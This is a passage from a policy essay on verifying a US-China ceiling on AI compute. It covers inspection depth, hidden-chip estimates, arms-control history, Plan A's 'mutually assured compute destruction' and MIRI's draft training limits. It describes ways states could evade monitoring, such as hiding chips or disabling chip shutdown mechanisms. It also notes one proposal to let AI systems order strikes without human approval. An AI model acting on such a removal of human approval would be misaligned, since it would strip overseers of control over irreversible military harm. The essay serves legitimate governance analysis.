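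The other possibility is to make the last step less revealing. Lawfare describes methods that let one state run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct, while the other state sees only the result. If such methods reduced B's burden from 0.2 million to 0.05 million, the remaining quota would cover it. Chinese specialists are interested in similar tools. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. But proofs about large AI workloads still take much more computation than proofs about chip counts, so these methods may not be ready when the schedule calls for them.

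### AI progress during the schedule

Missiles changed too quickly for a fixed inspection plan, and AI may change much faster. Melman (1958) warned in *Inspection for Disarmament* that a system designed for current weapons might not suit those of a few years later and would need constant revision. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about their field. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the letter implies that the companies are close to fully automating AI research.

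Suppose the on-site counts finish after two years, workload checks begin after five, and better methods every year double what each chip can do. When the counts finish, the 0.2 million chips that B could still hide would do the work of 0.8 million today, which equals all the hidden compute that the inspectors had ruled out. When workload checks begin, the same chips would do the work of 6.4 million.

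A would keep its lead as long as its methods improved as quickly as B's. But if the treaty is meant to keep both states below a dangerous level of capability, the ceiling might stop doing so before the schedule was complete.

The states could tie the steps to events instead of dates. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) calls for a pact that would not depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Under the schedule, if a model passed an agreed test for automating AI research, the next step could fall due within a month, and A would release the quota for that step at the same time.

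However, a trigger only works if someone notices that it has been met. Until step 4, inspectors can't see what the chips are running, so they would have to rely on released models or on what companies reported about unreleased ones. A company that was ahead would have a reason to keep quiet. The agreed test could also miss the ability that turned out to matter.

It would help if B gave A sealed workload records from the first day, long before letting anyone open them. Dong describes systems that keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Once the workload checks began, inspectors could pick records from earlier years to examine, so B couldn't use the waiting period for forbidden training without risking detection. The recording equipment would have to be in place at the start, so much of the work would come earlier, but B would still reveal little until the checks began.

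Governments also don't need to design the last step before taking the first. In his foreword to the Daedalus collection, Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to President Eisenhower, urged nations to try out arms-control measures "without insisting on a blueprint to completion". In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what. They think governments could implement all of these checks in about a year. They designed the checks for American export controls but say they could also help monitor international agreements.

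### What the two governments could agree first

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), the most recent joint work by Chinese and Western researchers, looks at how the two countries could verify AI safety commitments in general. The Safe AI Forum published it on November 24. It starts with preparation, which means turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For instance, a promise to limit compute would become a claim that a named data centre holds no more than a stated number of chips.

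The paper then discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. For a compute ceiling, natural examples would be inspectors in the halls, range proofs and network taps, respectively. It also considers how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. It cautions that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

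Joint testing has a good precedent. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, the two governments brought into force their 1974 treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. American and Chinese engineers could similarly practise sealing, opening and counting an inventory in a single test hall, and neither government would have to reveal anything about its national total. IFP also recommends using the official dialogue to prepare verification measures.

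Specialists on the American and Chinese governments expect the first agreements to cover subjects other than compute. Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years that builds confidence through narrow measures, starting with ones against the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for the first technical exchanges, because neither government wants dangerous knowledge to reach third parties. Cybersecurity is more awkward because the United States has accused China of hacking.

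Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes a similar suggestion in an article for CISS, the university's security institute, and would start with misuse by non-state actors. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) favours "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries share limited information about new threats and good practice. In a November column for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next", 2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue cover the duties developers have before they release a system.

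These proposals would expose much less than a chip count, and none of them requires a quota. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* even advises against trading concessions at this stage. It recommends that technical experts from both governments exchange information regularly, and that red lines wait until gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. Such exchanges could come before step 1 of the schedule, but they can't replace it, because A would learn nothing about B's hidden compute from a discussion of biological risks.

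The two governments would also need agencies able to run a schedule. Asia Society finds that in both countries the bodies that understand advanced models are not the ones with authority. The American centre that tests models depends on voluntary agreements with companies. Its nearest Chinese counterpart is a network of institutions and does not test models itself. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with technical subgroups, set up in phases, which might eventually take on some of this work.

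A schedule that took five years to reach workload checks would have to outlast at least one American presidential election. The AI dialogue that the United States and China opened in Geneva in May 2024 did not survive the change of American administration the following January. Asia Society blames this mainly on the delegations, which were made up of generalist diplomats and security officials who lacked technical capacity or authority over advanced models.

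## The case that such exchanges will not hold

The AI dialogue that began in Geneva required neither government to disclose much, and it still did not survive a change of president. An exchange of quota for inspection would require far more disclosure. Some sceptics doubt that rivals could agree on terms, because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may be too dangerous for the other. Others doubt that a state would keep to the agreement once it had learned what it wanted to know.

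### A model of when inspection works

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, conclude that the main obstacle to arms control is what inspectors would learn beyond whether a state is complying. They reason that arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both prefer to negotiate the outcome a race would produce and save the money. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why rivals so rarely do this, since an honest state could let inspectors in.

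Their model has two states, which they also call A and B. B might arm, and A wants to know whether it is doing so. Each round has four steps:

1. A makes B an offer on whatever they are disputing, or takes costly action such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. B decides whether to admit inspectors, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it chooses whether to arm. Arming costs money and may fail.
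4. A may detect a failed attempt, and is more likely to do so if B has admitted inspectors. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out anyway.

Inspectors may also see things unrelated to compliance, such as weak points in B's defences. In the model, this knowledge improves A's prospects in a war or arms race and worsens B's.

Without a deal, B keeps inspectors out and arms, and A either tolerates this or responds. A deal lasts only if B expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one round, *d* the chance that A detects a failed attempt, *k* the cost of the attempt, and *G* what B gains from new weapons compared with being caught. *S* is what the deal saves the two states together, and therefore the most A can offer B as a reward. If we ignore the discount that the model applies to later payoffs, B will not cheat in secret if

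[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*.

Suppose *p* is 10%, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. B's expected gain from cheating is 5, so A needs at least a 44% chance of detecting a failed attempt. If A's satellites already give it a 50% chance, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. If they give it only 20%, B has to let inspectors in.

A deal that lets inspectors into B must also leave A with no incentive to exploit what it learns. Suppose the two states have 100 to share and B could get 25 by expelling the inspectors and arming. A deal must give B at least 25, so it can give A at most 75. If inspections raise what A could gain by attacking from 70 to 74, a deal is still possible. If they raise it to 80, A would do better to attack, and B will foresee this and keep the inspectors out.

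A may need more transparency than B can safely allow. If B is safe only while A's chance of detecting a violation stays below 30%, and A needs a 44% chance, no level of inspection satisfies both. Offering B a larger quota doesn't help, because it makes the deal worse for A and so gives A more reason to break it.

Surprisingly, the model implies that the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors learned only whether B was complying. With perfect monitoring, A would discover cheating at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. The theory therefore supports limiting what inspectors see, as long as they can still detect violations.

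### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of cases. The first is Iraq, which had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security agency that protected him. That agency had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it.

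Saddam also had good reason to keep the inspectors out. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. State A could misread a refusal of the menu in the same way.

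Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could count them without inspectors. Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count this way, because a country could call up conscripts quickly or turn civilian aircraft factories over to military production. Inspection could have worked, as the Allies had shown by closely supervising Germany's disarmament after 1919. But the British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspection would reveal how dangerously low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers worried about possible enemies seeing this, and also that France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

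Cold War talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964. Similar talks succeeded later, after satellites could count missile silos from above. The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles are the best test of inspection, because the first round failed and the second succeeded. From 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and place. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial methods.

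In the second round, the United States proposed access to only one production plant. A sensor would show whether missiles leaving it were banned, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also reconsidered their military's objections and decided that the generals were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

These cases are good evidence of what leaders feared, but weaker evidence of how much the fear mattered. The United States wanted Saddam Hussein out of power, so it might have kept up the pressure even if he had opened every palace to inspectors. In the missile talks, the inspection procedures and Soviet attitudes changed at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which change produced the treaty. The arms races in the three sets of cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries,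 but we don't know how much of that spending better inspection methods could have prevented.

### Technology with civilian and military uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the problem worst. They classify 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each one. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used.

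| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: several ways to verify limits | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted access |
| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". AI chips seem to belong there, since an army and a hospital can use the same model of chip, and even the same data centre. Nuclear inspections are a poor precedent in this respect, because much less in a uranium enrichment plant is unrelated to the treaty.

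However, a ceiling on the total number of chips avoids half of the problem, because inspectors don't need to know which chips are military if every chip counts towards the limit. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have been easier to check than a ban on tanks, but it would have deprived their economies of cars and lorries. A compute ceiling would also restrict civilian use, though the loss would be smaller.

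Inspectors would still see inside buildings that contain other secrets. A rule about what the chips may do would also again require inspectors to tell one use from another. The dead zone is therefore a stronger argument against monitoring workloads at depth 3 than against counting chips at depth 2. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate, and the table can't separate the effect of technology from that of politics.

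### What B has lost if A cancels

A can withdraw the extra quota after inspection has revealed secrets that B can't take back. Suppose A gives B 0.65 million extra H100-equivalents for ten years in return for inspection at depth 2, and that this inspection is as bad for B as losing 0.6 million H100-equivalents. If the harm lasts all ten years, it comes to 6 million chip-years, where a chip-year is one H100-equivalent running for one year. B receives its compensation only gradually over the same period.

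| When A cancels | Compensation B has received (million chip-years) | Harm to B over ten years (million chip-years) | B's net result (million chip-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 0.65 | 6.0 | −5.35 |
| After 3 years | 1.95 | 6.0 | −4.05 |
| After 5 years | 3.25 | 6.0 | −2.75 |
| Never | 6.50 | 6.0 | +0.50 |

B comes out ahead only if A keeps its promise for more than nine years. The table assumes that B switches off the extra chips when A cancels. B could instead leave the treaty and keep them, but A would then be free to expand as well, and would know where B's data centres were and who supplied them.

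This changes the earlier condition for a workable exchange, which said that inspection must remove more possible hidden compute than it costs the two sides together. The benefit lasts only as long as the exchange, but the harm can last longer. If the exchange lasts *E* years on average and the harm lasts *T* years, both sides can gain only if

*E* × (*H*₁ − *H*₂) > *T* × (*c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ).

With full access, inspection removes 0.8 million of possible hidden compute and costs the two sides 0.7 million. To break even over ten years, the exchange would have to last 8.75 years on average. If the first year is safe and each later year carries the same risk of collapse, that risk can be no higher than about 3% a year.

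Some arms treaties have been that durable. Astral Codex Ten notes that START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted for decades before the arrangement lapsed in 2026. But the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in less than three years. According to Friedman, Plan A's own analysis estimates about a 48% chance that its agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6% a year, twice the limit in the example.

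The result is less discouraging if some of the harm fades. Data centres can't move, but a count of B's chips goes out of date as B buys more. If half the harm to each side ended when the inspections did, the exchange could tolerate a risk of just under 6% a year.

Managed access makes a much bigger difference. In the earlier example, it removed 0.65 million of possible hidden compute, while the two sides lost only 0.3 million. The exchange would then need to last only 4.6 years on average to be worthwhile, which allows for a risk of about 19% a year that it ends.

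### Whether the rivals want a deal

These calculations assume that both governments want some agreement and disagree only about the terms. Friedman thinks Plan A makes the same assumption and mistakes a shared danger for a shared interest. Washington and Beijing could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should lead, who should see the research and who should inspect military sites. Better monitoring can't produce a deal if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

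Friedman also argues that Plan A depends on each government having the other's strengths as well as its own. China can direct companies and build quickly, but it is much less suited to independent audits and honest disclosure about military projects. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but it can't reorganise an industry by command. Plan A would also have both countries declare and refit about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, although by its own assessment much of the verification work has not started or is behind schedule.

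Friedman disputes the claim by the plan's supporters that its verification is "trustless". Each state would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. It would also have to trust the other side not to use the inspections to spy. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own leverage over the chip supply, would want something in return for joining.

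*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, collects similar doubts. One commentator expects that China might accept equality with the United States but would refuse a treaty that confirmed American superiority. thezvi concedes that if so, the two countries probably have no terms that both would accept. In the example, B would still have less than 30% as much compute as A even with its extra quota, and Beijing might reject that ratio however light the inspections were.

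China may also think it doesn't need a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months. It points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, and might not see a few months' delay in AI as a threat to its survival. One of the plan's authors replied that a side falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become keener if China caught up. But a deal requires both governments to want it at the same time.

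The broadest objection is that rivals' aims conflict too much for arms control to work. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia are building up their forces to replace it. Neither would accept limits on the forces it needs to do so. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who said that arms control works best when it is needed least. Britain and the United States, for example, could easily agree to limit their forces against each other, but they have no need to.

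Trachtenberg's main historical example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American officials hoped it would make Moscow feel less need for large offensive forces, but the biggest Soviet build-up came afterwards. He also cites repeated Soviet and Russian violations of arms treaties, including the one on intermediate-range missiles.

This is good evidence that a treaty won't turn rivals into partners, but a compute ceiling doesn't depend on partnership. In Coe and Vaynman's model, A and B remain enemies and can still gain by avoiding an arms race. The missile treaty also eliminated a class of weapons while the superpowers were still rivals, though Russia later broke it. Trachtenberg's argument is strongest if Beijing expects to win the competition, because a government that expected to lose might want limits whatever it thought of the international order.

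### Better tools and new leaders

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could make agreement easier. States could rely on a neutral inspector who reports only whether each side is complying, although Iraq's experience shows why they might not trust one. They could use better satellites and sensors, which reduce the need for inspectors. Agreement should also be easier between open societies, because an inspector reveals less about a country when its press has already reported much of what the inspector would see.

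Better satellites can reduce the number of inspectors that the inspected state has to admit, while better shielding can let it safely admit more. The missile sensor of the 1980s provided such shielding, and network taps that give inspectors only hashes would serve a similar purpose. But better tools don't make governments willing to use them.

*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) explains why governments may lack that will. Politicians who seem eager for a deal invite the other side to demand more, so each government has a reason to appear uninterested. American officials would not want to make concessions over Ukraine to get an arms agreement, for instance, while Russian officials might want to save arms control as a bargaining chip. Talks can therefore fail long before the two sides discuss inspections.

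A change in domestic politics may remove this obstacle. The Soviet leaders who accepted inspections in the 1980s overruled objections that their predecessors had supported. Governments can also change their minds quickly in an emergency. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* compares an AI agreement to the lockdowns and huge public payments of 2020, which almost nobody had thought possible that January. It adds that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until the parties signed.

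Weisiger is more doubtful about crises. The Cuban Missile Crisis pushed Washington and Moscow towards arms control, but it isn't clear that later false alarms of nuclear attack had the same effect. A government can also draw the wrong lesson from a crisis, such as that threats work or that secrecy protected it. An AI accident might persuade one government to slow down and another to hide its work more carefully.

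New leaders can also end agreements. The naval treaties of the 1920s and early 1930s broke down after political changes in Germany and Japan. Friedman therefore suggests starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, such as conditional relief from export controls, and passing domestic laws to help the agreement survive a change of leader. In the example, requiring A to give a year's notice before cancelling B's quota would guarantee B another 0.65 million chip-years and time to negotiate.

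### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A has a much more drastic way to make concessions reversible. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep running. If China caught the United States breaking the agreement, it could stop the messages and destroy the data centres without attacking American territory, and the United States could do the same to China.

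Each country would also keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in the proportions that existed before the deal. If the agreement collapsed and the two governments destroyed everything built under it, the American lead in compute would return from 1.75:1 to 10:1. The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

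This partly solves the commitment problem, because each side would hold something the other values. In the example, A would gain 0.65 million chips' worth of advantage by cancelling B's extra quota. If B could switch off 0.65 million of A's chips in return, A would gain nothing by cancelling, assuming A minds losing a chip as much as it minds B gaining one. That would put only 6.5% of A's compute at risk. Continue messages would suit this smaller arrangement well, since B could resume them after a dispute, whereas neither side could undo a bombing.

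Plan A puts far more at risk because it is meant to deter a secret attempt to build superintelligence, which could be worth more to a government than any number of chips. Under the plan, governments hold back AI software while compute keeps growing. If the agreement then failed, developers could improve their software on much larger computers than they would have had without it. Forethought calls this accumulated compute "dry tinder".

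The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make such a burst of progress about five times faster. In the scenario, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033, which would make progress 25 times faster, and another 100-fold by 2040, which would make it about 600 times faster in total. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A treaty that froze compute would avoid most of this danger.

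Forethought doubts that the threat of destruction would work, for three reasons:

- **Detection might be too slow.** If inspectors needed several days to confirm a violation, the cheat might already have finished or copied its best models elsewhere.
- **So might destruction.** The cheat could defend its data centres with troops or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in the chips.
- **The victim might decide not to retaliate.** If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return.

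The last problem is that fear of retaliation, which in nuclear deterrence stops a government from attacking, would here stop China from punishing a violation. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy the cheating country's chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of that country's economy. Forethought considers letting AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy both economies before anyone checked it.

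False alarms would be likely, because a violation would be hard to recognise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether a training run was dangerous. Plan A has no set procedure for settling such disputes. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents argue by telephone until Xi agrees to a ban. A state might also use its power to destroy chips for reasons unrelated to any violation. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it could gain an advantage by destroying both countries' chips.

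Friedman adds that data centres built to be vulnerable would tempt governments to strike first. A country can hide nuclear missiles in submarines and still retaliate after an attack, but these data centres would have no such protection. In a crisis, each government might hurry to destroy or seize the other's before losing its own. Mongolia and Canada might also object to hosting the targets. One commentator thezvi quotes can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to it, though thezvi thinks they might if the investment were large enough.

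A third AI power would also complicate the arrangement. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and the others were within reach of the United States, the United States could no longer stop a European project alone. It would have to rely on China to destroy the data centres within China's reach.

Even if everything worked as planned, destruction would reverse only the gains in compute. Plan A requires developers to publish their algorithms, so China would keep the American methods it had learned and probably the most advanced chip technology. Each government would also still know what its inspectors had seen in the other's data centres.

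## How much hidden compute a ceiling can tolerate

Inspectors can count only the chips they can find, just as a government can threaten to destroy only the data centres it can find. Because inspectors can't prove that a country has no hidden chips, a treaty has to be safe even if they miss some. The number they can safely miss depends on how low the ceiling is and on what the signatories fear.

### Wiesner's argument

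Jerome Wiesner argued in Daedalus in 1960 that inspection has to improve as a treaty permits fewer weapons. A few hidden missiles make little difference when each side keeps a large force, but they could make their owner the only armed power if a treaty bans missiles altogether. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, calls the graph of this relation the Wiesner curve.

Wiesner reported that physical methods of estimating past production could leave 50 to 500 large nuclear weapons unaccounted for. He considered a treaty that allowed each side 200 missiles in concrete shelters. An attacker would need 1,000 missiles accurate to about a mile for a 90% chance of destroying all but 10 of the other side's 200. An attacker with 500 hidden weapons, and a missile for each, would have only 700 missiles.

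If the treaty allowed 50 missiles a side instead, an attacker using five missiles per target would need 250. The 500 hidden missiles would be twice that number, so inspections that were good enough for the first treaty would no longer be enough.

Wiesner thought this offered a way around the dispute between the two governments over Soviet fears of spying and American fears of hidden weapons. They could begin with modest cuts and modest inspection, then reduce their forces further as the inspectors gained experience. He didn't want them to stop after the first cuts, because large forces increased the danger of accidental war and countries without nuclear weapons might not tolerate them. He also advised readers to be suspicious of such calculations, because the results depend heavily on missile accuracy, which is hard to determine.

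### Hidden compute as a share of the ceiling

For compute, the equivalent measure is hidden compute divided by the ceiling. If *H* is what State B could hide and *C* is B's ceiling, the hidden share is

*h* = *H*/*C*.

With 0.2 million H100-equivalents hidden, *h* is 10% at a ceiling of 2 million and 100% at a ceiling of 0.2 million. The lead State A can rely on is its lead on paper divided by 1 + *h*. In the next table, both states' quotas shrink in the same proportion and inspection stays the same.

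| A's quota (millions) | B's quota (millions) | Hidden share of B's ceiling | Lead on paper | Lead A can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10% | 5:1 | 4.5:1 |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 5:1 | 4.2:1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 100% | 5:1 | 2.5:1 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1,000% | 5:1 | 0.45:1 |

In the last row, B could secretly have more than twice as much compute as A. To keep the hidden share at 10% with a ceiling of 0.2 million, inspectors could miss at most 20,000 of B's hidden chips, about a quarter of the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

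This differs from the earlier exchange, in which deeper inspection earned B a larger quota, because both quotas now move together and A's own chips offset whatever B hides. In the earlier exchange, A's quota stayed fixed and A worried about B's total, so each hidden chip that inspectors ruled out made room for a legal one.

### A higher ceiling with lighter inspection

If A will tolerate a hidden share of *t*, the same relation puts the lowest ceiling that a given level of inspection can support at *H*/*t*. The table assumes that A will tolerate 10% and that the lead on paper stays at 5:1.

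| Inspection | B could hide (millions) | Lowest ceiling for B (millions) | Ceiling for both states together (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips counted on site, full access | 0.2 | 2 | 12 |
| Chips counted on site, managed access | 0.35 | 3.5 | 21 |
| Declared sites and totals only | 1.0 | 10 | 60 |

The two states could therefore do without inspectors in their data centres if they accepted a joint ceiling of 60 million instead of 12 million. B would avoid the 0.6 million burden of having its chips counted, and A would avoid its own burden of 0.1 million. This would narrow the transparency-cost gap by 0.5 million without any payment to B, which neither a larger quota nor a smaller lead can do.

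The higher ceiling is less safe because five times as much compute could run legally and B could hide five times as much, even though the hidden share would still be 10%. At the global growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the two states would take about 16 months to reach that ceiling, and until then the treaty would restrain neither of them. A government that cares only about its lead might accept this, but one that fears what any developer could build with 1 million secret chips would be worse off.

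A higher ceiling also helps only if hidden compute doesn't grow in proportion to it. Chips smuggled in before the treaty are a fixed stock, but an operator who diverts a share of each new delivery will hide more as deliveries increase. If B can hide a fixed amount *H*₀ plus a fraction *g* of its ceiling *C*, the hidden share is *H*₀/*C* + *g*. With 0.1 million fixed and a fraction of 5%, the hidden share falls from 10% at a ceiling of 2 million to 6% at 10 million, but always stays above 5%. If the fraction alone were above 10%, no ceiling could bring the hidden share down to 10%.

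### MIRI's low training limits

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is close to the strict end of Wiesner's curve. It sets no total for chips, although its governing council could limit production. What it limits is the number of calculations, or operations, that developers may use to train a model:

- It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations.
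- For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the limit is 10²³.
- Runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would also monitor them.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the ban's threshold.

To enforce limits this low, inspectors have to find small groups of chips. The draft requires owners to place any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate how soon clusters of different sizes could reach the limits, and they set deadlines for registering them.

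| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the deadlines roughly match the time a cluster would need to complete a banned run. It is less certain whether inspectors could meet these deadlines. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

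Raising the training ceiling is an option here too. Under the 16-chip limit, a hidden cluster would need two years to complete a banned run. If the treaty allowed training runs of up to 10²⁶ operations, a 1,600-chip limit would give inspectors the same two years, and they would have a much better chance of enforcing that limit. But developers could then legally train models with a hundred times as much compute.

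In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not their share of all chips. If 500,000 hidden chips are enough to train a dangerous model, they are enough whether the rest of the world has 1 million chips or 200 million. Inspectors would therefore still need to track down the chips already in circulation, even if new ones soon far outnumber them.

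### Plan A's large monitored capacity

Plan A, which lets compute grow enormously inside monitored data centres, is near the other end of the curve. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would cap what models can do, raise the cap together in steps, and then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans.

Plan A tolerates far more hidden compute than MIRI's draft does. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Plan A's analysis assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal. It estimates that China could take between 0.1% and 1.4% of world compute (an 80% range) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 0.2 million to 2.8 million, with a median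 of 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone later discovers the project. In the scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the total.

But the same 500,000 chips, working together at half their maximum speed, would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 34 minutes. In a year, they could perform about 16,000 times that many operations.

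Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, can accept a stock of this size because it requires only that the covert project not reach superintelligence before the legal researchers have learned to build it safely. Astral Codex Ten says that even with the missing 1.5% of chips, the covert project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. About half of the scenario's 200 million chips are used for AI research, and without a deal those 100 million would produce superintelligence in about a year. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes progress about five times faster, so a tenth of the compute would make it about five times slower. At that rate, a covert project would need these times to do the same year's work.

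| Hidden compute (H100-equivalents) | Share of world compute | Time to do one year's research |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 41 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 19 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 12 years |

A covert project could finish sooner than this estimate if it copied the methods that Plan A requires developers to publish. If those methods made 3 million hidden chips three times as effective from the start, the project would need a little over five years instead of 12 and would finish well before 2040.

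The size of the legal stock also affects how much a small hidden project matters. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would have 0.05% of the world's compute under Plan A. If governments had instead dismantled most of the chip supply, the same project might have a large share of what remained. However, governments frightened enough of AI to destroy their chip factories would probably be less tempted to start such a project, and more willing to bomb one they found.

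### How reliable the estimates are

Nobody has measured how many chips a determined state could hide. Plan A estimates how much a competent government could divert despite the main ways of finding chips. Large data centres are conspicuous, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC can help trace the rest. Members of the Plan A team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain about them.

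MIRI's draft gives no estimate of how many chips would escape its search. It says only that smugglers have probably taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China already. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate has a fuller method behind it, which approaches the same quantity from two directions:

- The diversion estimate adds up alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, then allows for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its median is about 530,000.
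- The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each sells, with an allowance for chips that bypass the market. Its median is about 700,000.

The agreement between the two estimates is only modest evidence, because both have wide ranges and they share some cases. The biggest unknown in the diversion estimate is the share of smuggling that journalists and prosecutors have discovered. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. If all of the roughly 300,000 alleged H100-equivalents had reached China, total smuggling would be about 375,000 at a discovery rate of 80% and 3 million at 10%.

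These figures also differ slightly from hidden compute, because Beijing might declare smuggled chips under a treaty and could hide chips it had bought legally or made itself. The smuggling estimate is still a useful test of the two ways of measuring danger. The combined median of 660,000 chips was about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Growth to Plan A's 200 million would cut that share to 0.3%, even if no one found any of the smuggled chips.

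### What better algorithms do to the numbers

More efficient algorithms have the opposite effect. The staged disclosure example assumed that they double what each chip can do every year, but Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the operations needed to train a model to a given level have fallen by a factor of about three each year. After five years at that rate, 0.2 million hidden chips could do as much as nearly 50 million can today.

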